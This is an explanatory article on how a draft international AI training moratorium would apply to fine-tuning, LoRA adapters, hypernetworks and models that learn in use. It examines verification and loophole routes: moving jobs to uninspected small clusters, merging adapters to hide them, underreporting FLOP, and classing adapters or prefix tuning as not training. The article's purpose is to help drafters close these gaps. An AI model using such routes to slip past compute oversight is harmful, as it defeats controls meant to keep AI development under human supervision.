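# Fine-tuning, adapters and continual learning under an AI training moratorium

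## What a training moratorium permits, and why fine-tuning is a hard case

A moratorium on AI training bars developers from making more capable AI models but lets people keep using existing ones. Its proponents usually fear that a much more capable system could escape human control, and they want time to work on that problem without switching off services people already depend on. The rule therefore has to separate making a model from running one. This is fairly easy for most of what an AI company does, but hard for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning is training in every technical sense, but it is also an ordinary part of the service. For example, a law firm pays for a model that drafts in its house style, and the provider supplies it by fine-tuning an existing model.

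No binding halt on frontier AI training appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In the US Congress, a ban on superintelligence and a mandatory "kill switch" are still proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

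### Weights, training and inference

A neural network turns input into output through a long series of arithmetic operations, using stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), combines them with its weights layer by layer, and produces the next token. Running a trained model this way is called inference, or serving, and does not change the weights.

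Training is any computation that adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance. The developer runs text through the network, measures how far the output was from the desired one, and works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. Pre-training is the first and largest round, on a huge body of general text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

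Engineers measure both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication or one addition. The usual estimates are about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token for inference and about 6 for training. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives both figures from a single layer. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training uses the same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which consists of two calculations of 2 FLOP each, bringing the total to 6. The first calculates how the error would change if the layer's weights changed, which the developer needs to know to adjust them. The second calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, and the result is used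 in the backward pass through the preceding layer.

Let C = AB, where A holds the inputs for N tokens, B is a P × M matrix of weights, and L is the error. The forward product takes 2NPM FLOP. The two backward products, Aᵀ(∂L/∂C) and (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, take 2NPM each. The total is 6NPM FLOP for PM weights and N tokens, or 6 FLOP per weight per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the same count.

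The estimate counts only active parameters, which are those the model uses on a given token. The distinction matters for large models because many are mixtures of experts. These hold many parallel blocks of weights and send each token through only a few, so they can store far more parameters than they use on any one token.

These rules of thumb leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. For a model whose internal vectors are about 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined at around 64,000 tokens of text, so fine-tuning on very long documents takes more compute than estimated. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same 2:1 ratio of backward to forward work, but a ratio nearer 3:1 for most layers when batches are small, because the arithmetic for updating the weights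 is then no longer negligible.

Reinforcement learning departs further from the estimate. *sGPO* (2026) breaks down one recipe that uses about 10 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 to generate text, 2 to process that text with a frozen reference copy of the model, and 6 to update the model. The update includes its own forward pass, which brings the forward passes to 6 of the 10 FLOP. Forward passes involve the same arithmetic as serving a customer, so an inspector who looked only for backward passes would undercount the run's compute.

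### The draft agreement

The most detailed text of a moratorium is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the size of training runs, restrict research into better algorithms, and gather AI chips into declared facilities under inspection. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would administer the limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but their draft is useful to anyone writing a rule on fine-tuning because it contains working definitions.

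Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Its examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The definition has no minimum size and no exception for commercial purpose, so a five-minute job for one customer counts as a training run, as does creating a frontier model. The definition also seems to cover adapters (small sets of added weights, trained while the original model stays fixed), because parameters are described broadly as whatever specifies the flow of information through the network.

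The draft defines post-training more broadly than ordinary technical use does, to include both any training run after a model's pre-training and any training of an AI that predates the agreement. Without the second part, a developer could resume pre-training an old model on a trillion fresh tokens and claim the more generous limit for new models.

The training limits do not cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, so they let a provider adapt a model through prompting as much as it likes. The separate definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes post-training but explicitly excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". The definition of a training run excludes prompting by implication, because instructions and documents in a prompt change the model's output without optimizing any weights.

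The draft sets three thresholds, each in FLOP per run:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, a run needs a report in advance, approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the Strict Post-training Threshold, post-training is illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, all training is illegal.

Lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the operation count, because the draft uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. The CTB may change the thresholds and exempt activities it considers safe.

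Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but they instead limit the amount of computation used to train it, measured in FLOP. Developers can estimate FLOP before a run starts, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the drawbacks of this measure, including its uncertain effect in post-training. Researchers have studied the link between FLOP and capability fairly well only for pre-training, which makes FLOP a weaker basis for regulating fine-tuning.

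The Strict Threshold is explicitly precautionary. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars and is somewhat smaller than the runs behind near-frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI expects models below the threshold to be safe with the algorithms of that time. It also wants a margin, because the FLOP needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold each year and it imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the time of writing. MIRI calls the threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with pre-agreement algorithms and data, is not enough to produce superintelligence.

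Post-training has a separate limit because of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these have openly released weights. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using such models, the authors argue, but they can stop people from modifying them heavily. This argument supports a lower limit for post-training, but not the specific figure of 10^23 FLOP, which neither the notes to Article IV nor the *Considerations* der-ives. The risk is also different. A new model is trained from scratch with at most 10^24 FLOP, while post-training starts from a base model that may already have used ten times that much or more. (MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.) The risk from post-training depends on how much a further 10^23 FLOP, or a hundredth of that,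 can advance a model already at the frontier, and the calculations that justify the Strict Threshold do not settle this.

The Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Models trained from scratch at that scale have so far appeared harmless. Monitoring the band above the threshold would also let the CTB see whether algorithms were still improving despite the research ban.

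In that band, a developer must submit all training code and data before the run begins, use only techniques on an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility. The CTB can ask for copies of the model at any stage and can order a pause. Another version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, has the same numbers but treats 30 days without a response from the authority as consent, unless the authority gives notice that it needs longer. A company that wants to run a large fine-tuning job for a client would face very different rules under the two versions. Under both, a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.

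### A lawful run on a restricted cluster

A hypothetical example helps put these numbers in proportion. A site with 10,000 H100 chips serves a single model with 37 billion active parameters, which its developer trained before the agreement came into force. The site is an inference cluster, a group of AI chips that the operator has declared to inspectors as used for serving models.

Serving one token takes about 74 billion FLOP on this model (2 × 37 billion), and training on one token takes about 222 billion. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. That is about 990 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. The example site has 625 times as many chips, so the times would be 625 times shorter if the work spread over them without loss. The token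 counts and the last column of the table are calculated from these assumptions and do not appear in the draft.

| Threshold | Rule above it | Tokens of training on the example model | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 45 billion | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training illegal | 450 billion | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
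| 10^24 FLOP | All training illegal | 4.5 trillion | 2 years | 28 hours |

Epoch AI suggests assuming 30 percent of peak speed for large language models, which would make every time in the table two-thirds longer. This would not change the overall conclusion much.

Suppose a customer of the site wants the model fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of its own documents. The job takes about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. A single server with eight H100s could finish it in about five minutes. Read alone, the third paragraph of Article IV lets parties and the companies within their jurisdiction conduct such a run "without oversight or approval from the CTB".

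Article VII, by contrast, requires the site's operator to accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage, because the site is far above 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which a cluster must sit in a declared facility. Inspectors may use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, the operator's own declarations, and reruns of declared workloads. The CTB may also limit the bandwidth between chips, their FLOP per second and their memory bandwidth, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The rationale given for the limit on bandwidth between chips is that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables can serve models but cannot effectively train them.

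Article VII has categories for "permitted inference" and "prohibited training", but none for permitted training, such as a fine-tuning job of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A slow cable cannot make an exception for this job, because it restricts communication between chips whether or not the run is legal. (A job small enough to fit within one server might escape the restriction altogether, which is a separate problem.) Articles IV and VII do not strictly contradict each other. Article IV exempts small runs from approval, and Article VII governs what particular chips may do, so a job can be lawful in itself and still not be allowed on an inference cluster. But the draft leaves it to the CTB to say whether that is so, and a provider reading Article IV alone would misunderstand its position.

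Drafters could treat this as an error and add a sentence allowing any run below 10^22 FLOP at any site, but the table shows why inspectors might object. With 16 chips, going from a legal run to a prohibited one takes months of continuous use, which makes the limit much easier to enforce. At the example site it takes hours. A cluster allowed to do small training runs at full speed would have the connections, software and staff for large ones, and inspectors who noticed training under way would have 17 minutes before the run needed an approval it did not have. Small jobs could also add up to a large total, since about 4,500 customers with jobs of 10 million tokens each would together reach 10^22 FLOP. Whether a regulator should count their runs together is a separate question.

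Total computation doesn't distinguish the cases either. At the rate assumed in the table, the site performs about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, close to the Strict Threshold, and all of it is legal if the chips only serve the model. (Real serving would probably run slower, but not by enough to make the total a useful test.) The same daily total could come from pure inference or from a long illegal training run. Inspectors have to know what kind of work the chips did, and every permitted training job at the site makes that harder to establish. If the CTB concludes that it cannot verify what the chips are doing, Article VII requires the operator to power them off, so a fine-tuning business that made verification harder could end the site's right to serve anyone.

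Scher and colleagues also write that a new technique that made much better use of fine-tuning operations would pose a major risk to the agreement and its verification, and that there might be little warning of it. A FLOP allowance that looks harmless with the fine-tuning methods of 2025 could become unsafe with better ones.

A flat prohibition on training at inference clusters also has a flaw, because it could push fine-tuning to sites without inspectors. Article V lets owners keep clusters below the 16-chip line outside declared facilities, provided they do not link them into larger ones, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training. The customer's job needs one server for five minutes. A provider barred from running it at the declared site can copy the model to a few chips elsewhere, where Article IV allows the same run and no inspector is present.

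## How customer fine-tuning and adapters work

To fine-tune a commercial model, a customer gives the provider a file of examples. The provider runs a training job on its own chips and returns a model name that the customer can use in its requests. The training method depends on the feedback the customer supplies, which can be answers to imitate, pairs of answers with the better one marked, or a program that scores answers. OpenAI's developer guides describe all three methods in detail, although the company is now winding down its fine-tuning service.

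### From uploaded data to a served model

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies the answers it wants. A law firm might pair 500 past requests from its lawyers with the memos the lawyers approved. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the training file needs at least 10 such examples, and OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100. At this stage, the provider has stored some text but done almost no computation. The customer then specifies a base model, the file and a training method. The base model can come from an earlier fine-tuning job, so a customer can fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

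The job works through the examples in small batches. For each example, the model reads the prompt and the desired answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is token number t of the desired answer. The backward pass then finds how each trainable weight affects L, and a procedure called an optimizer moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. While the job runs, the chips hold the weights, the gradients (the results of the backward pass) and the optimizer's running averages. The provider can discard everything but the weights afterwards. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. OpenAI makes one after each epoch, which is one full pass through the file, and keeps the last three.

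Anyone checking a declared job needs to know the number of epochs as well as the file size, because the amount of training depends on both. The job on 10 million tokens in the earlier example takes 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP with one pass over the file and 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP with three.

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in a category fail. This testing is inference, as is all later use of the model. The customer puts the new model's ID in its requests, and the provider's servers use the matching weights to answer them.

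Preference tuning suits customers who find it easier to recognize a better answer than to write one. The customer supplies a prompt with two answers and marks the one it prefers. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* lists typical uses such as writing summaries with the right focus and chat messages with the right tone. Google tunes its Gemini models on the same kind of data, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*.

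Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method OpenAI uses, involves two versions of the model. The provider updates one and keeps the other frozen as a reference. Both compute how probable each answer is. If g is the preferred answer and b the other one, the loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(β [log(p(g)/p_ref(g)) − log(p(b)/p_ref(b))])

where p comes from the updated model, p_ref comes from the reference, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the updated model favors g over b more strongly than the reference does. OpenAI lets customers set β between 0 and 2, and a higher value keeps the model closer to its previous behavior.

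By the usual rules of thumb, the reference model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the updated model takes 6, for a total of 8. The job also processes two answers for every prompt. A provider that makes several passes over the data can compute the reference model's scores once and reuse them. The lasting product is again a checkpoint. OpenAI recommends running a supervised job on the preferred answers first, then DPO on the resulting model, so one customer order may involve two training runs.

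In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program that scores each answer. The customer doesn't need to supply example answers for the model to imitate. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, the grader scores them, and the provider adjusts the model's weights based on the scores. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that fills in security questionnaires from a company's policy document. Half of the score depends on whether the model chose correctly among "yes", "no" and "needs review", and the other half depends on how a separate AI model rates its explanation.

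In a reinforcement fine-tuning job, the model generates most of the text during the job itself. OpenAI limits the training file to 50,000 examples, but the model writes several answers to each, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. One experiment in *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 answers. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, part of its reference documentation for programmers, lists a "compute_multiplier" among the settings for reinforcement jobs, so two customers with identical files can order different amounts of computation. The provider has to store the prompts, the grader and the checkpoints, and to keep the generated answers and their scores at least until it has used them. An inspector would see a lot of ordinary text generation interspersed with weight updates, and a regulator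 has to decide how much of that generation to count as training.

### How LoRA represents a change

Any of these three methods can either change all of a model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or train only an adapter. OpenAI says it uses the customer's file to update the model's weights, which could describe either approach. An inspector would have to ask the provider which one it uses.

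The commonest adapter method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can change every entry of W, but the possible changes are restricted because every column of BA is a mixture of the same r columns of B. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W frozen. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. They also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

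An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a realistic size for a large model, has 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 131,072 weights each, or 262,144 together, which is 1/256 of the original number.

The saving over a whole model can be larger still, because the developer can adapt only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two of the matrices in each attention layer at rank 4, which shrank the stored checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines later got better results by adapting all layers, which produces larger files. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, its adapters ranged from 3 million weights at rank 1 to about 700 million at rank 256. Using the word "adapter" in a rule would therefore do little to specify the size of the change.

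### Why the file shrinks more than the computation

The rank-16 adapter has 256 times fewer weights than the matrix it modifies, but training it takes about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning because the frozen weights still take part in nearly every step.

Full fine-tuning takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and LoRA saves only the 2 used to calculate how the error depends on the matrix's own weights. Those weights are frozen, so LoRA does a similar but far smaller calculation for A and B instead. It still needs the forward pass and the calculation of how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, because the error signal must pass back through the frozen matrix to reach adapters in earlier layers.

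Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA takes 2N² + 6NR multiply-adds per token for an N by N matrix and an adapter of rank R, while full fine-tuning takes 3N². Each multiply-add is 2 FLOP. The table applies these formulas to the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix.

| Method | Weights trained | Share of the matrix | FLOP per original weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67,108,864 | 100% | 6.00 |
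| LoRA, rank 256 | 4,194,304 | 6.25% | 4.38 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 262,144 | 0.39% | 4.02 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 16,384 | 0.02% | 4.00 |

Raising the rank from 1 to 256 makes the adapter file 256 times larger but increases the computation by only 9 percent. The measured saving over full fine-tuning roughly matches the prediction. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, each chip processed 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA took about a quarter less time per token.

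A limit on file size therefore restricts how much an update can store, while a limit on FLOP restricts how much computation goes into producing it. If a regulator allowed only adapters of rank 16, a customer could train one for the model with 37 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens or on 100 billion, and the file would be the same size. The smaller job would take about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP and the larger about 1.5 × 10^22, which is above the draft agreement's Monitored Threshold. Full fine-tuning of the same model on 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 10^16 FLOP, roughly a millionth of that threshold, but could change every weight and produce a file as large as the model. Experiments are needed to establish how either limit relates to what the model learns.

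Developers might also underreport adapter training by counting only the trainable weights. For the rank-16 adapter in the table, applying the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter to those weights alone gives about 1.6 million FLOP per token. The true figure is 270 million, about 170 times as many. If the whole model had the same proportions, a run declared at 10^22 FLOP on this basis would have used about 1.7 × 10^24, which is above the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues define FLOP by the number of operations done, so the correct count under their draft includes the work done with frozen weights. It would still be sensible to state on the declaration form that this work counts.

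LoRA saves more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning stores gradients and optimizer data for every weight, while LoRA stores them only for A and B. For GPT-3, this reduced the memory required from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as generating text from the same model, and that LoRA needs only slightly more than generation. A cluster set up to serve a model is therefore almost ready to train adapters for it, so inspectors cannot expect the hardware to look very different when adapter training begins.

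### Serving many adapters from one model

Because an adapter is small and the base model doesn't change, a provider can serve many customized models from one copy of the base. Hu and colleagues estimate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

The server keeps the base weights in memory along with a collection of adapters. When requests from several customers arrive together, it passes them all through W as a single batch, which is the expensive part. It then takes each request's input x through that customer's own A and B, and adds the result:

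output = Wx + BAx

At rank 16, the extra step adds about 0.4 percent to the arithmetic for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. Thinking Machines notes that widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang already work this way. A server may therefore switch adapters many times a second without training, so a monitoring system that treated every switch as evidence of training would produce constant false alarms.

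Alternatively, the provider can merge the adapter by calculating W + BA once, storing the result in place of W and serving it like any other model. This removes the extra step from every request. The provider can also reverse the merge by subtracting BA to recover W, and then add another customer's BA. But all requests in a batch then use the same adapter unless the server keeps separate copies of the model.

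Merging hides the adapter from anyone who looks only at the model file. The merged matrix has the same dimensions as the original, and nothing marks what the adapter added. An inspector with a trusted copy of the base model could subtract its weights from the merged weights and would find a low-rank difference, apart from rounding errors. Without that copy, the inspector would have no obvious way to separate the adapter from the base model.

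### Private and shared changes

A private adapter applies only to requests that carry one customer's model ID, and everyone else still gets the base model. A shared change reaches every user, because the provider either merges it into the common weights or attaches the same adapter to all requests. The training can be identical for both, with the same data, FLOP count and resulting file. They differ in how the provider directs requests, which the provider can change long after an inspector has approved the training job. If drafters want lighter rules for private adapters, they need a condition on how the provider serves the adapter as well as one on how the provider trains it.

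A private adapter can still affect many people, because the customer may be a company that puts the fine-tuned model into an app with millions of users. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls anyone who modifies another developer's model a downstream developer. It notes that these developers often tailor a model to one task, but that some make more general changes. A modification can increase risk, sometimes unintentionally, by improving the model's capabilities or weakening its safeguards.

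A provider can also be its own customer. An internal team could order an adapter that makes the model better at programming in general, use it privately for a month and then release it to everyone. Although the adapter began as a customer job, its release would amount to a new version of the provider's model, which is what a moratorium is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues consider making the original developer responsible, for example by requiring it to limit which modifications others can make. They expect some regulation of this kind to be necessary, but warn that original developers cannot foresee every risk and might restrict harmless changes to protect themselves. They discuss regulation in the EU and UK, not a moratorium. Their approach still fits hosted fine-tuning well, because the provider receives the data, runs the job, stores the result and can refuse any of these steps.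 It fits much less well when the weights are public, because customers can then train on chips the original developer does not control.

### The claim that adapters are not training

A provider might argue that a ban on training does not cover adapters. By this argument, a training run optimizes an AI's parameters, the AI is the base model, and making an adapter is not a training run because it leaves the base model's file unchanged.

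The claim that the AI is only the base model is weak, because the base model and the adapter produce the customer's answers together. The output of an adapted layer is Wx + BAx, so the adapter's matrices A and B determine how information passes through that layer just as the base model's W does. They are therefore parameters under the draft's broad description, and they were optimized by a gradient-based method. The definition of a training run has no exception for weights stored in a separate file.

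A provider can merge a base model and adapter into a single set of weights that gives the same answers, apart from rounding. This shows the problem with the argument that making an adapter is not training, because the same job would then count as training or not depending on how the provider saved the result.

The argument has somewhat better support elsewhere in the draft. The definition of "methods used to create frontier models" exempts prompting by excluding any method that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged. Read literally, that exclusion also covers LoRA, which adds new parameters without changing the existing ones. But the definition of a training run has no such exclusion. Drafters could remove the doubt by adding "including parameters added to an existing model" to both definitions.

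Prefix tuning, which Hu and colleagues discuss as a rival to LoRA, is harder to classify. The developer uses gradient descent to find strings of numbers that occupy part of the model's input, where a written prompt would otherwise go. It is more sensible to classify the method by how the provider produces these numbers than by where it puts them. On that basis prefix tuning is training, because the numbers come from an optimization run on training data, with forward and backward passes through the whole model. A provider could still plausibly call it prompting, since no weight matrix changes and the numbers take up space in the input as a prompt does.

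The definition covers optimization but not the use of its results, so loading or merging a finished adapter is not a training run. Merging a rank-16 adapter into the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix uses no training data and takes about as much arithmetic as passing 16 tokens through the matrix. An inference cluster could therefore receive adapters from another site and serve or merge them without doing any training. Drafters who want to control what a cluster serves as well as what it trains need a separate provision.

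### Commercial fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is phasing out customer fine-tuning. According to its published timeline, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on May 7, 2026 from organizations that had never run one, and on July 2 from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for many customers will be soon. The supervised fine-tuning guide lists three base models, all from the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI scheduled the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for shutdown in October 2026, and the other two for January 14, 2027. It recommends replacing those two with GPT-6 Luna, which is not on the guide's list. It is unclear whether o4-mini, the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, is still available.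 It is not listed among the upcoming shutdowns, but it would also be missing from that list if OpenAI had already shut it down.

These dates show that a fine-tuned model depends on its base. A LoRA adapter is a correction to one specific set of weights, so a customer who loses access to the base model has to train again on another. Under a moratorium, new base models would stop arriving and providers would have less reason to retire old ones. Demand for fine-tuning might then grow, because it would be one of the few ways left to improve a service.

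Google Cloud offers supervised and preference tuning for Gemini models. It describes the result as a model that combines newly learned parameters with the original, which sounds like an adapter. Tuning support can lag behind the release of new models. In a forum post titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer whose tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down on June 17, 2026 complained that no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. This is one user's account from earlier in the year, and Google may have added support since.

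Microsoft and Amazon also sell fine-tuning through their cloud platforms. In February, Microsoft (2026) published instructions for running DPO on its Foundry platform. In March, Amazon added 12 open-weight models to a service that offers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). The largest is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose original training took about five times the draft's Strict Threshold. Under the draft, no one could train such a model from scratch, but Amazon's customers could keep post-training the existing one if they stayed under the lower limit for post-training. Amazon's service is "serverless", meaning that Amazon manages the machines and decides which chips run each job. It would therefore also have to keep jobs off any cluster where a moratorium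 forbade training.

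## Personalization and models that learn while in use

Customers order fine-tuning, but a system can also change as people use it. Personalization makes a model behave differently for one user or organization, through either stored text or changed weights. In continual learning, a deployed model repeatedly learns from new experience while keeping its earlier abilities. In late 2026 most AI products seem to adapt to their users through stored text, but the coding company Cursor updates a model's weights from user traffic several times a day, and researchers have published ways to change weights during a conversation. The draft agreement's definition of a training run is easy to apply to some of these methods and hard to apply to others.

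### Long context, notes and retrieval

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. If a user pastes in a contract, the model can answer questions about it for the rest of the conversation. The server stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache (KV cache), so it doesn't have to process the contract again for each new word of an answer. The model itself doesn't change, and the provider can delete the cache afterwards. Several companies offer windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and 2 million tokens is about 25 novels.

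Saved notes carry information from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's Claude appears to remember its users because Anthropic keeps chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult like an attached file, according to Transformer. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, a program similarly searches a larger collection, such as a set of documents or the web, and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. The provider decides how long to keep the stored text and whether it serves one person or a whole company.

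None of this is a training run under the draft, for the same reason that prompting is not. That holds even if the notes greatly improve the system's work, or if an AI agent rewrites them by trial and error for months. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself to do better at a task, whether by updating the weights, changing how the model behaves during inference, or improving the software around the model. The draft's definition covers only weight updates, so a ban on training is much narrower than a ban on self-improvement.

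### Adapters trained for one user

A provider could instead train a LoRA adapter on each user's conversations. For the example model with 37 billion active parameters, training an adapter on 100,000 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP. About 680,000 such updates would reach the Monitored Threshold, and a service with millions of users could run that many in one night.

Raw text is often poor training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called SEAL, in which the model writes its own training data. A model with 7 billion parameters had to answer questions about short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, without the passage in its prompt. The unmodified model answered 32.7 percent correctly. Training it on the bare passage raised this only to 33.5 percent, but adding a list of implications the model had drawn from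 the passage raised it to 39.7 percent.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the model write more useful implications. The model wrote five versions for each passage, and the researchers trained an adapter on each one, tested it on the questions, and reinforced the version that gave the best result. After two rounds of 50 passages, accuracy reached 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent achieved with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, on grid puzzles, the success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent, but the test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right training settings.

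SEAL involves training at two levels. An outer process teaches the model to write training data, and an inner process trains an adapter on that data. The draft covers both, even though the model chose the data, because the definition depends on whether a process optimizes parameters. The two rounds produced 500 trial adapters. On a literal reading of the definition, each was a separate training run, even though the researchers needed most of them only for a test score. Zweiger and colleagues report that one trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, so all 500 would take about four to six hours if run one after another.

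The change persists as an adapter, which normally affects only the user whose data went into it. "Self-Adapting Language Models" also describes a possible AI agent that would write a self-edit after each interaction and use it to update its weights. Under the draft, such an agent would start a new training run every time it finished a task.

### Adapters generated in one forward pass

Training an adapter for every document or user is slow, so several groups have trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce adapters directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Given a document, the hypernetwork produces an adapter in less than a second. The base model can then use the adapter to answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

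The frozen base model first processes the document. At each layer, the hypernetwork takes the base model's internal results for all the document's tokens and condenses them into a fixed number of vectors, equal to the adapter's rank. It then turns each vector into one row of the adapter's matrix A and one column of its matrix B. The system splits a long document into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, generates a rank-8 adapter for each and stacks them, so ten chunks give an adapter of rank 80.

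The hypernetwork acquires this ability through ordinary gradient-based training on many documents. If c is a document, x a question and y an answer, its developers adjust the hypernetwork H to minimize

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first distribution comes from the base model θ with the document in its prompt. The second comes from the same model with the generated adapter and no document. Training therefore pushes the adapted model to answer as though it had just read the document.

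On SQuAD, the adapted model achieved 82.5 percent of the score that the base model gets with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also tested whether the models could find a four-digit number hidden in filler text. The base model, which has 2 billion parameters and a context window of 8,000 tokens, failed on texts longer than its window, while the adapted model stayed nearly perfect up to 40,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the base model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer, and the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes. A generated adapter therefore loses some of the information in a text, but it can hold text too long for the prompt.

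Training the hypernetwork is clearly a training run, but it is much less clear whether using it counts as one. Under the draft, a process counts only if it "optimizes" parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". When the hypernetwork produces an adapter, it calculates no loss and compares no alternatives. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which presents a related system, describes the general approach as adaptation by "a forward pass rather than a gradient search". Producing an adapter also resembles ordinary reading, in which a forward pass turns a document into a KV cache, which is also a set of numbers that changes later answers. Charakorn and colleagues found that their design can output a compressed KV cache in place of an adapter.

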